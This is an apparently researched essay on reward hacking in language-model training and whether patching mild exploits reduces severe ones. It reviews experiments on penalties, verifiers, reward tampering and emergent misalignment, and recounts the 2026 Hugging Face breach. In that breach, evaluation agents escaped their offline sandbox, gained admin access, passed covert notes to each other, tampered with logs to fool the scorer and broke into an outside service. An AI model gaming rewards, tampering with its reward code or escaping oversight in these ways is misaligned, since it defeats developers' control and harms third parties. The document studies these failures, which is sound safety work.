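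They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In counselling, the policy writes the next reply to a patient, and the reward model is based on clinical psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, it writes short stories, and the reward model is based on readers' preferences. They measured quality separately with MindEval, in which a judging model rates simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6, and with a creative writing benchmark scored from 0 to 100.

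| Training reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while quality fell. Policies trained with penalties scored lower with the reward model but higher on the benchmarks. Even their final versions beat the best ones trained without penalties, so developers couldn't have matched them by stopping ordinary training early. But the policies trained with penalties also declined somewhat from their best.

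GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, so it might have favoured replies without the flaws it had listed. When two other models re-rated the counselling sessions, the final gaps were even larger, at 0.52 and 0.70 points, which makes favouritism an unlikely explanation. However, no clinicians rated the sessions, and each condition had only one training run. Most of the benefit was in style. Averaged over the last 50 steps, the score for natural, unrepetitive language was 3.66 with penalties and 2.52 without, while the score for clinical accuracy was 3.73 with penalties and 3.54 without.

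### What the penalties caught

The proposer found 20 flaws in counselling, including stacked questions, unrequested lectures and elaborate restatements of what the patient had just said. By the end of training without penalties, over 90% of replies to new conversations showed at least one of these flaws, and the average reply showed more than four. With penalties, the average was below two. This comparison overstates the patch's benefit, because the patched policy had trained against exactly this list.

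Some flaws spread to most outputs when nothing penalized them. In the unpatched runs, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". In the patched counselling run, "Okay" spread just as quickly until a penalty covered it.

Common flaws became much rarer after the proposer listed them, but they persisted at low rates. Rare flaws disappeared within a few steps, and their penalties left the list. Because the penalties for common flaws stayed, the list tended to grow. Flaws that disappeared sometimes came back. In creative writing, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25, dropped out, and had to be added again at step 45.

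If the reward were running out of flaws, the proposer should find fewer new ones as training goes on. The table shows how many penalties appeared in each list for the first time.

| Training steps | Counselling | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 6 | 6 |
| 51–100 | 5 | 5 |
| 101–150 | 3 | 2 |
| 151–200 | 6 | 2 |

New penalties became less frequent in writing but not in counselling. A new penalty doesn't necessarily mean a new exploit, though. Five of the counselling penalties, added between steps 25 and 177, concern unrequested explanations of why a symptom matters or a technique works. The policy may have found variants that the earlier wording missed, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts. Or the proposer may have described much the same behaviour five times, despite the check for duplicates.

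The slowdown in writing doesn't show that the exploits were running out, partly because the proposer reads so few responses. Suppose a flaw appears in 10% of responses, spread evenly across prompts, and the proposer recognizes every example. It then has about an 84% chance of seeing the flaw under at least two prompts in one round. If the flaw appears in 1% of responses, the chance is about 4%. If it appears in 0.1%, the chance of this happening even once in the 40 rounds is only about 2%.

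The policy may also need more than 200 steps to discover an exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judging model one bias in each of eight training runs, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The policy exploited six of the biases, starting between steps 68 and 478, and never exploited the other two. Only three of the eight would have been visible at step 200. Step counts aren't directly comparable between experiments, but 200 steps without an observed exploit are weak evidence that a reward is sound.

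The policies tended to take longer to find a bias that rarely coincided with good answers early in training. Ordinary training reinforces good answers along with whatever else they contain, so an exploit that usually accompanies good answers is reinforced early.

### Retraining the reward model

Penalties subtract points for the effects of the reward model's flaws but leave the flaws in place. Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the counselling reward model itself. They made about 15,000 new comparisons, each pairing a reply that had none of the 20 listed flaws with a reply to the same prompt that had at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original ones, trained a new reward model, and used it to train a policy.

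The policy exploited the new reward model too. As before, MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. When the researchers ran Dynalize with the new reward model, the proposer found 15 flaws, which they describe as "mostly different" from the original ones.

Some of the old flaws seem to have survived, since both lists include stacked questions and restating the patient's words. One new flaw was that the policy ended conversations with curt fragments such as "Night", which is almost the opposite of the old padding. Much of the original list concerned replies that were too long or elaborate, so the new comparisons may have led the reward model to score brevity too highly. The heaviest length penalty described earlier also did damage beyond the feature it targeted.

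The new reward model's accuracy on the standard test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one, so developers couldn't have judged from this measure whether the correction had worked. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces over-optimization to errors among the highest-scoring responses, where reward models fail to distinguish excellent answers from very good ones. A model produces few such responses before reinforcement learning, so a reward model can do well on ordinary comparisons and still be easy to exploit.

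A single round of retraining corrects a reward model for the kinds of response that an earlier policy wrote. That correction then stays fixed while a new policy moves towards whatever the model still overvalues. Penalties written during training can target the new behaviour, but only once it is common enough for the proposer to detect. Adding these evolving penalties to the retrained reward model gave better results than using the retrained model alone.

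The experiment doesn't rule out retraining as a fix, because the researchers retrained the reward model only once and the way they chose the new comparisons may have limited the benefit. Each preferred reply had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so any flaw that the old model rewarded and the proposer had not listed could appear in the preferred replies.

Patching can be worthwhile even if exploits never run out. The patched policies ended up better than the best unpatched ones even though the proposer was still finding flaws. If the next flaw is always something like an extra question or an unnecessary reassurance, an endless supply of them mainly means more maintenance work. Studying counselling style can't show whether patches like these also affect severe exploits.

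### The best case for convergence

Several rounds of retraining can do better than one. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round they collected new preferences between responses from the latest policy, trained a new reward model, and optimized a policy against it. They didn't list exploits or write penalties. They used a much larger reward model in place of human annotators and treated its scores as the true reward.

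The gap between the proxy reward and the true reward shrank with each round. In the first round, the true reward collapsed when the policy had moved far from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at similar distances. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some exploitation remained under every method tested.

The best results came from keeping the preferences from all earlier rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each time. When the researchers instead continued training the previous round's policy, it often failed to recover from earlier exploitation, even though the reward model had improved.

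This is good evidence that patching can converge, but the result depends on labels that are correct by definition. If human annotators prefer flattery, collecting more of their choices will teach the reward model to prefer it too, and the gap between proxy and annotator could close completely while the policy kept flattering people. The models were also small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and at most 160 million in the reward models, so the policy may have had fewer exploits to find.

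### Better verifiers, incomplete rubrics

Developers could also try to make the scoring more accurate from the start. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested this on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper for the ICML conference. Each question had its own rubric, and a model called the verifier judged which criteria an answer met. They trained some policies with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and others with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), then checked the results with a panel of three stronger models.

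Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the policy had just started earning credit for and measured what share of them all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The strong verifier greatly reduced exploitation, but roughly a fifth of the policy's new credit was still undeserved. These figures are conservative, because credit counted as undeserved only if all three panel members rejected the criterion. The shares of undeserved credit didn't fall towards zero as training continued, so there is no sign that the policy was running out of verifier mistakes to exploit.

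The kinds of verifier mistake hardly changed between the two verifiers or during training. Policies earned false credit by meeting only part of a criterion, leaving a required point unstated, or addressing the right topic without making the required claim. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many of these mistakes in total. This is some evidence against redirection, because better checking reduced exploitation without shifting it to another kind of mistake.

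A stronger verifier couldn't correct the rubric. After medical training with the strong verifier, the panel's models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, the same models preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. In a sample of the rubrics, about 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, so even a perfect verifier would have rewarded the policy for adding material. Under 9% of the weight depended on whether the answer was correct or left something out.

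The strong verifier roughly halved the medical policy's decline in overall quality and reduced the science policy's decline even more. As with the evolving penalties, each configuration had only one training run, and the panel's judgements are imperfect.

### Ten failures and a held-out test

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more optimistic result from Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each kind in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

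For each benchmark, the researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left even one benchmark at its starting level scored zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly worsened the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

The researchers did judge success on a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. For all ten failures, the method that scored highest on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out one. The researchers then used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so it was no longer an independent test of those methods. Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, was a more independent test because they hadn't used it to choose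 the methods. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on Petri for almost every failure and conversation length.

These fixes also reduced forms of misbehaviour that the agents had not targeted. The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, because methods optimized for a single benchmark did not generalize. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, disguised harmful requests in three ways, so a method that handled only one disguise would have scored poorly. Patching one observed exploit at a time is closer to optimizing for a single benchmark.

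The search also gave the agents an incentive to cheat. A monitor caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of those attempts was among the reported results.

Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had good benchmarks, so the study can't show what happens to exploits that nobody has described. They also did not test whether the improvements persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In the counselling experiment, the retrained reward model's new weaknesses became apparent only after further training against it.

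## Does removing mild exploits reduce severe ones?

Developers who treat mild exploits as a warning need patches that also make deception and tampering less likely. Whether a patch does this depends on what mild and severe exploits have in common.

### What a common cause would predict

According to the common-cause claim, a single learned disposition, such as a tendency to pursue a high score by any available means, produces both mild and severe exploits. If training away the mild ones weakens that disposition, the severe ones should become rarer too. In simplified form, the rates of mild exploits ($m$) and severe exploits ($s$) are

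$$m = a\,d + u, \qquad s = b\,d + v$$

Here $d$ is the strength of the disposition, and $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly it affects each kind of exploit. The terms $u$ and $v$ cover exploits with causes of their own, such as padding that the model copied from its training data.

Suppose mild exploits appear in 20% of responses and severe exploits in 0.3%. Suppose also that the disposition accounts for 15 of those 20 percentage points and for all the severe exploits. A patch that cuts $d$ by two-thirds reduces mild exploits to 10% and severe ones to 0.1%. A patch that instead cuts $a$ by two-thirds also reduces mild exploits to 10%, but severe ones stay at 0.3% because the disposition is as strong as before and the model has only learned to act on it less often in the patched setting.

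To test the claim, researchers could train away a mild exploit in one group of models, give a second group the same amount of unrelated training, and then offer both groups the same opportunities for a severe exploit. If the mild exploit nearly disappeared in the first group but the severe one was equally common in both, the claim would have failed for that pair of exploits. Both exploits might still come from one disposition that the patch hadn't reached, but that wouldn't help a developer who was relying on the count of mild exploits.

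Most experiments test whether teaching a model mild exploits makes it commit severe ones, which is easier than testing whether removing mild exploits reduces severe ones. A positive result is evidence that the two share a cause, but a model that learned to cheat through flattery could keep cheating after it stopped flattering.

### From flattery to reward tampering

Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first direct test in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a language model on a series of tasks that each offered a dishonest way to earn reward, ordered from the mildest exploit to the most severe. In an early task, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views, and in a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then tested it on a task kept out of training, in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

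The model trained on the series of tasks rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about one in 730), and in 7 of those it also took steps to hide the change. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. The first model's rate is tiny, but nobody had trained it to tamper with its reward.

Denison and colleagues then retrained the model not to exploit the early tasks, which made tampering rarer but did not stop it. Adding training for harmless behaviour to the original tasks did not prevent it either.

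The fall in tampering supports the common-cause claim, since the retraining included no mention of the reward code. The remaining tampering is harder to interpret. The retraining covered only the early tasks, so a habit the model picked up from the checklist could have survived it. Or the model may have learned something as narrow as "don't flatter". Either way, a developer who looked only at the early tasks would have seen the exploits disappear from them and could not have known that some tampering remained. A safety test of 1,000 trials would probably not have helped much, because even at the original rate of tampering it would find no cases about a quarter of the time.

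The experiment was also artificial. The researchers had arranged the tasks so that each prepared the model for the next, and a real training run might contain no such sequence. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study with more realistic training. In that 2025 study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, models learned to hack rewards during reinforcement learning at Anthropic and then misbehaved in other ways too. Training on human feedback eliminated the misbehaviour in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model carried out tasks with tools.

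That result is more worrying than the one from 2024, because the safety training seemed to have worked completely on tests that resembled it. In other results, a correction did reduce hacks it hadn't targeted, but those hacks were similar in severity to the targeted ones. For example, the penalty in *Countdown-Code* also reduced hacks on other coding problems.

### Do exploits spread more easily than corrections?

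In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how exploits and corrections carry over between sycophancy, excessive length and code gaming (writing the expected outputs into a program or manipulating its tests). They trained a policy, the Hacker, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model, and a classifier, the Auditor, to recognize the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activations.

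The Auditor then served as a patch in ordinary training, where the reward became

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

$R$ is the reward model's score, $A$ is the Auditor's estimated probability that the response is genuine rather than an exploit, and $\gamma$ sets the severity of the penalty. At $\gamma = 2$, the setting used for sycophancy, a response with $A = 0.5$ keeps a quarter of its reward.

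A Hacker trained only on sycophancy gamed 28.3% of coding tasks, versus 4.2% for the model before reinforcement learning. Mitigation trained on sycophancy lowered code gaming from 61.3% to only 48.2%. These figures suggest that learning a mild exploit easily leads to a worse one, and that correcting the mild exploit does little to reverse this.

But the two comparisons start from different models. The first measures how sycophancy training changes the coding behaviour of a model that had done no reinforcement learning. The second starts with a policy trained by reinforcement learning until it gamed most coding tasks. Beigi and colleagues don't explain how they produced the 48.2% figure, but they apparently trained a policy on code while an Auditor trained on sycophancy adjusted its reward. If they had instead corrected a policy's sycophancy and then tested it on code, it would have gamed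 far more tasks than the uncorrected Hacker did (48.2% against 28.3%), which is hard to believe.

The experiment probably tested whether a detector built for one exploit helps against another. That is useful to know, but if this reading is right, nobody removed sycophancy from a model to see whether code gaming fell.

A fairer comparison divides each effect by the largest one available. Training directly on code raised gaming by 57.1 points, and training on sycophancy raised it by 24.1 points, 42% as much. An Auditor trained on code lowered gaming by 41.7 points, and one trained on sycophancy lowered it by 13.1 points, 31% as much. The table gives the same calculation for every pair.

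| Trained on | Tested on | Share of exploiting that carried over | Share of correction that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Code gaming | 42% | 31% |
| Length | Code gaming | 32% | 23% |
| Code gaming | Sycophancy | 62% | 52% |
| Code gaming | Length | 53% | 55% |
| Sycophancy | Length | 61% | 91% |
| Length | Sycophancy | 15% | 89% |

Between sycophancy and length, the two mild exploits, corrections carried over better than the exploits did, so exploits don't always spread more easily than corrections. Corrections carried over worst from either mild exploit to code gaming, which is the direction that matters for an early warning.

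Even the 31% may overstate the effect. The Auditor trained on sycophancy could barely recognize code gaming. Given one genuine and one gamed solution, it would rank them correctly 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An ordinary penalty for drifting from the starting model, which has nothing to do with sycophancy, lowered code gaming by almost exactly the same amount, to 48.5%. So the Auditor may simply have weakened the reward and slowed the policy's learning of every exploit.

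The figures for exploits are more informative. A policy that had never been rewarded for gaming code did so nearly seven times as often after learning to be sycophantic, which is hard to explain unless the two behaviors share something. The results need replication, partly because the paper does not always describe them accurately. Beigi and colleagues write that training on all three exploits together produced higher rates than training on any one, but in their own table this is true only of length.

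### Misbehaviour that returns with the right prompt

A patch could also weaken the disposition everywhere except in settings like the one where the model learned it. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by deliberately inducing *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

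They studied three ways of preventing this: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and rewording the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. After each, they asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, then asked them again with a feature of the bad training data added. For models trained on insecure code, this was usually an instruction to answer as a Python string.

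| Training | Added cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chat examples | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users had requested for teaching | A note saying the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

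The first three rows are for GPT-4o and the last is for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o showed almost no effect in the teaching experiment (0.3%), so the results vary by model.

A developer who used only the standard questions would have passed every model in the table. In the mixing experiment, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code. With the cue, it gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time.

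The result in the third row is encouraging. Ordinary chat training after the bad examples left a misbehaviour rate of 0.41% with the cue, mostly from two of the eight questions. This training resembles a patch more closely than mixing does, because developers apply it after the model has learned the bad behaviour, and it removed nearly all the misbehaviour the tests could detect. A rate of 0.41% could still matter in a model that millions of people use.

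One way to reword the prompts is *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction calling for the bad behaviour to every training example that shows it. This is meant to make the model learn the behaviour as a response to the instruction rather than as a general tendency. The technique targets the link between mild and severe misbehaviour and doesn't try to stop the mild kind. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in their reinforcement learning runs, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. Severe misbehaviour can therefore become rarer while the hacking continues, and the number of mild exploits would then overstate the danger.

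The instruction can itself become a cue for the behavior. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on thousands of ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when questions had the same format as those 90. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the models almost never did so. But they did so nearly every time when the test included that instruction, and some did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

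Cues had less effect when the training was closer to reinforcement learning. The original instruction brought back misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had learned from another model's answers and 11.6% of the time when it had learned from its own. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on answers alone and 3.1% after training on answers and the reasoning behind them.

All of this evidence comes from small-scale training to imitate deliberately bad examples, with no reward for the misbehaviour. A model that has learned to hack rewards might not limit its misbehaviour to certain contexts in the same way, but MacDiarmid and colleagues' result suggests that it can, since their models behaved well in chat and badly when using tools. The cues for reward exploits would presumably be features of the training tasks, such as a test file or a grading script. A developer checking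 whether a patch had reduced severe exploits would need to test the model in settings with such features, and a set of chat questions would be close to the worst test.

### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was a severe exploit that nobody set up as an experiment. It happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to work without internet access. OpenAI's August technical report lists a series of earlier incidents involving an internal store of software packages that the agents could use.

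| Date (2026) | What agents did | What OpenAI did at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Faced with a task it couldn't complete offline, one tried to reach the internet through the package store | The report describes no response |
| 12–13 May | Several began leaving notes for one another in the store | The report describes no response |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through the store | An internal team noticed around this time |
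| 26–27 June | Some gained administrator access to the store during an evaluation | Responders investigated an alert and advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use crashed the store | Took it offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known routes |
| 8–13 July | Some built a new message board, reached the internet by another route and broke into Hugging Face | Detected suspicious activity on 19 July |

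Before the crash, staff had already seen disallowed internet access in May and traced an alert to the evaluation in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance when they made their repairs in July.

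Those repairs are the clearest case of a patch made before the breach. The agents quickly returned by another route, which looks like Yudkowsky's "nearest unblocked strategy". But further training on the repaired system probably didn't produce the new route, because the agents that found it came from a model that had trained while the old message board and internet access were available. By the time OpenAI closed the old routes, the model had apparently learned something more general than how to use them.

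OpenAI later searched its training records and found milder exploits that it had not noticed at the time. One agent, asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original, got hold of the original and copied it. It earned full credit, and training reinforced the copying. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the model behind most of the breach, and in one run, attempts to probe off-limits systems also became more common.

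Unauthorized communication between agents followed a different pattern. Its overall rate stayed roughly level through one OpenAI training run, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. A developer tracking only the overall rate would have missed that increase. This is only one run, and OpenAI measured it afterwards with better search methods than it had during training, but it is direct evidence that the frequency of a mild exploit can be a poor guide to how often the severe version occurs.

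The tasks also contributed to the breach. The 898 ExploitGym problems included 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved problems made up 22% of the total but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. Agents allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board. As in Wong and colleagues' experiments, cheating was most common where honest work was unlikely to succeed. If impossible tasks cause both mild and severe exploits, the common cause lies in the environment, and penalizing one kind of cheating would not remove it.

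OpenAI also found that its models could become over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Those instructions may be effective, but an evaluation run only under those conditions would have found little sign of what the same models did in the research environment.

### Answers or the scorer?

Investigators describe the agents' goal differently. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions online so that they could cheat. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR, which investigated the breach with Redwood Research, concluded that they were trying to understand how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarizes METR and Redwood's findings: within four hours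 the agents had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task, and they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs.

The accounts may describe different stages of the same effort, because an agent that already has the answers still needs the scorer to accept them. OpenAI also reports attempts to deceive the automated grader, but little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

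The difference determines which mild exploits should have counted as warnings. If the agents were trying to find answers, the breach was an extreme form of a very common kind of cheating. OpenAI says that most cheating consists of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, and that it can be hard to say where a legitimate shortcut ends. If the agents were mainly trying to get around the scorer, the relevant warnings were the rarer attempts to mislead a grader, which would have been hard to see in a general count of cheating.

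### Did patching hide a warning?

OpenAI writes that it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had observed. It also found in retrospect that cheating had increased during training. The patches may have pushed the cheating out of sight, or every patch may have worked and OpenAI's checks never covered the remaining hacks.

The published record doesn't show which of these happened. OpenAI has not said which hacks it patched in this model's training or when, or whether other forms became more common afterwards. The outside investigation doesn't answer these questions either, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The earlier incidents from training were out of scope, according to METR's statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

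Plenty of warning survived whatever patching OpenAI had done. Agents were leaving each other notes and getting onto the internet for weeks, and staff saw some of it. On this evidence, the failure to act on visible signs contributed more to the breach than any loss of them. In a case where patching did hide the warning, there would be few signs beforehand and perhaps none in the record. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and, for the most serious ones, to investigate which motives were behind them and how training produced those motives. To judge the effect of patching, investigators would also need a dated list of the hacks that developers had already trained away.

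## What does a falling count of visible exploits show?

Without such a list, developers and outside investigators mostly have to rely on counts of the exploits caught before and after a patch. How much they can learn from a fall in the count depends on what share of exploits the checks still catch and whether the patch targeted the exploits being counted.

### The count and the detection rate

Let $N$ be the number of exploits a policy produces in a fixed number of responses, and $d$ the share that the checks catch. The visible count is then

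$$V = d\,N$$

Suppose that before a patch the policy produces 1,000 exploits and the checks catch 50%, so developers see 500. After the patch, the policy produces 600 and the checks catch 10%, so developers see 60. The visible count has fallen by 88% and the true count by 40%. The patch helped, but developers who judged it by the visible count would think the reduction was more than twice as large as it was.

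Comparing the counts before (0) and after (1) separates the two effects:

$$\frac{V_1}{V_0} = \frac{d_1}{d_0}\cdot\frac{N_1}{N_0}, \qquad 0.12 = 0.2 \times 0.6$$

The true count has fallen if the detection rate fell by a smaller proportion than the visible count did. In this example, 60 visible exploits would mean that the true count had not changed if detection had dropped to 6%, and that it had risen if detection had dropped further. It therefore takes a larger drop in detection to explain a large fall in the visible count than a small one. If the count had gone from 500 to 450, a drop in detection from 50% to 45% would account for the whole fall.

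In the run where Wong and colleagues' probe lost sensitivity although the policy never hacked, the share of known hacks it caught fell from 89% to 48%. A loss of that size would lower the visible count by 46% if the number of exploits stayed the same, but it could not explain a fall of 88% on its own.

The detection rate can also fall even if the monitor doesn't change, as in the earlier example where the policy switched to the variant that the monitor usually missed. Developers could retest the monitor on its original examples, find it just as accurate as before, and still miss most of the policy's current exploits.

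If nobody checks the flags by hand, false alarms affect the count too. If 10,000 responses contain 100 exploits, a monitor that catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest responses raises 555 flags. If training then teaches the policy to avoid whatever makes honest work look suspicious, and the false-alarm rate drops to 1%, the monitor raises 159 flags. The number of flags has fallen by 71%, but the policy exploits the reward as often as before.

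To estimate $d$, developers need to estimate how many exploits they missed. One way is to run two different checks and count the exploits that both find. METR's two methods found four and three real cases, with two in common, which suggests a total of about $4 \times 3 / 2 = 6$, one more than the five they found between them. These counts are small, and the estimate assumes that an exploit missed by one check is no more likely to be missed by the other. Training against a monitor can break that assumption. When Wong and colleagues trained policies against one judging model, other judges also became less accurate.

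### Patched and unpatched exploits as evidence

Even a large fall in the count may not help much in deciding between two explanations: the patch removed the pressure to exploit ($R$), or it removed only the visible forms ($F$). Bayes' rule gives the effect of an observation $E$ on the odds between them:

$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(F \mid E)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(F)}\cdot\frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid F)}$$

The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, measures how strongly the observation favours one explanation over the other. This table uses invented probabilities for illustration, and its final column assumes that the two explanations started out equally likely.

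| Observation | Probability if the pressure is gone | Probability if only visible forms are gone | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the pressure is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched exploits fall | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Patched exploits do not fall | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Exploits never trained against fall | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.0 | 89% |
| Exploits never trained against do not fall | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 18% |

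A fall in the number of patched exploits is only weak evidence that the pressure to exploit the reward has eased, because developers would expect that number to fall either way. They designed the patch to lower it, and if the patch had failed, they would probably have revised it until the number fell.

On these numbers, one fall in exploits that nobody had trained against provides as much evidence as nearly forty independent falls in patched exploits. Forty monthly reports on the same patched exploit would provide much less, since each one mostly repeats the last.

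The result for unpatched exploits depends heavily on the assumed 0.10 chance that they would fall with the pressure still in place. They might fall even then because the policy has shifted to other behavior, or because the patch slowed its learning in general. For example, the Auditor that Beigi and colleagues trained on sycophancy lowered code gaming, but by no more than an ordinary drift penalty did. If that chance were 0.4, the likelihood ratio would be 2 and the final figure 67%. Developers therefore need to look at unpatched exploits that would probably have stayed common if the pressure had remained.

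### What a fixed test set cannot separate

Lamparth and colleagues prove two theorems about the related problem of telling whether a correction to a reward has worked. Evaluators usually test a corrected reward on an *audit set*, a fixed collection of prompts and answers. For each answer they can record the original proxy reward $\tilde R$, the corrected reward $M(\tilde R)$, features $\Phi$ such as length and confidence, and even the true reward $R$ if someone could supply it. An audit score is any number calculated from these records, such as how often the reward model gives the higher score to the better of two answers.

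The insufficiency theorem states that no audit score can always separate success from failure. The researchers construct four cases that differ only in the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Every audit score $B$ is the same in all four,

$$B_1 = B_2 = B_3 = B_4$$

yet after training on the corrected reward, the four policies show four different outcomes from the table used earlier for the length penalty.

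The simplified model from that section shows how this can happen. The patch removes the reward for length, and the average of every other feature then changes by minus its correlation with length, divided by $\beta$. The important correlations are those in the starting model's own answers. With $\beta = 1$, and changes measured in standard deviations, four starting models could give these results:

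| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 | Contaminated success |
| −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | Overcorrection |

On the audit set, evaluators would see each time that the reward no longer depends on length but depends on everything else as before. Knowing the true quality of every audit answer wouldn't help, because those answers don't show what else a particular model changes when it stops writing long answers.

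There is some evidence of this problem in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench trained the weakest policy.

Scores based only on rankings also miss changes in the reward's scale, even when the starting model is fixed. Doubling every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect as halving $\beta$. In the earlier example, where a one-point lead made a response about seven times as likely as another, doubling the rewards would make it about 55 times as likely. Corrections generally change the reward's scale, so a ranking test can miss a large change in how strongly training favors higher-reward responses.

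The choice of audit set can also change the correction, because developers use the set to estimate how much the reward depends on the unwanted feature. In one of the researchers' simulations, shifting that feature's average in the audit set was enough to change the outcome from harmful substitution to contaminated success.

### What the trained policies can show

The sufficiency theorem covers measurements on what the policies write after training. Let $\pi$ be the policy trained on the original reward and $\pi'$ the one trained on the corrected reward. Evaluators measure

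$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R], \qquad \Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j]$$

where $\phi_j$ runs over every undesirable feature except the one the patch targeted. The rule is then to read the outcome off the earlier table, using $\Delta J$ to find the row and the $\Delta_j$ to find the column.

This theorem is less surprising than the other, because the researchers define the outcomes by these same quantities. It is still useful because the rule never uses the change in the patched feature, the figure that developers would most naturally report.

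Both theorems assume that training finds the exact optimum of the objective with its drift penalty. They also require bounded rewards and features, and the features must be distinct and able to vary separately. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the last requirement can fail for text, since a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks. To apply the rule, evaluators must also know the true reward and list the undesirable features, and a clean result covers only the features they listed.

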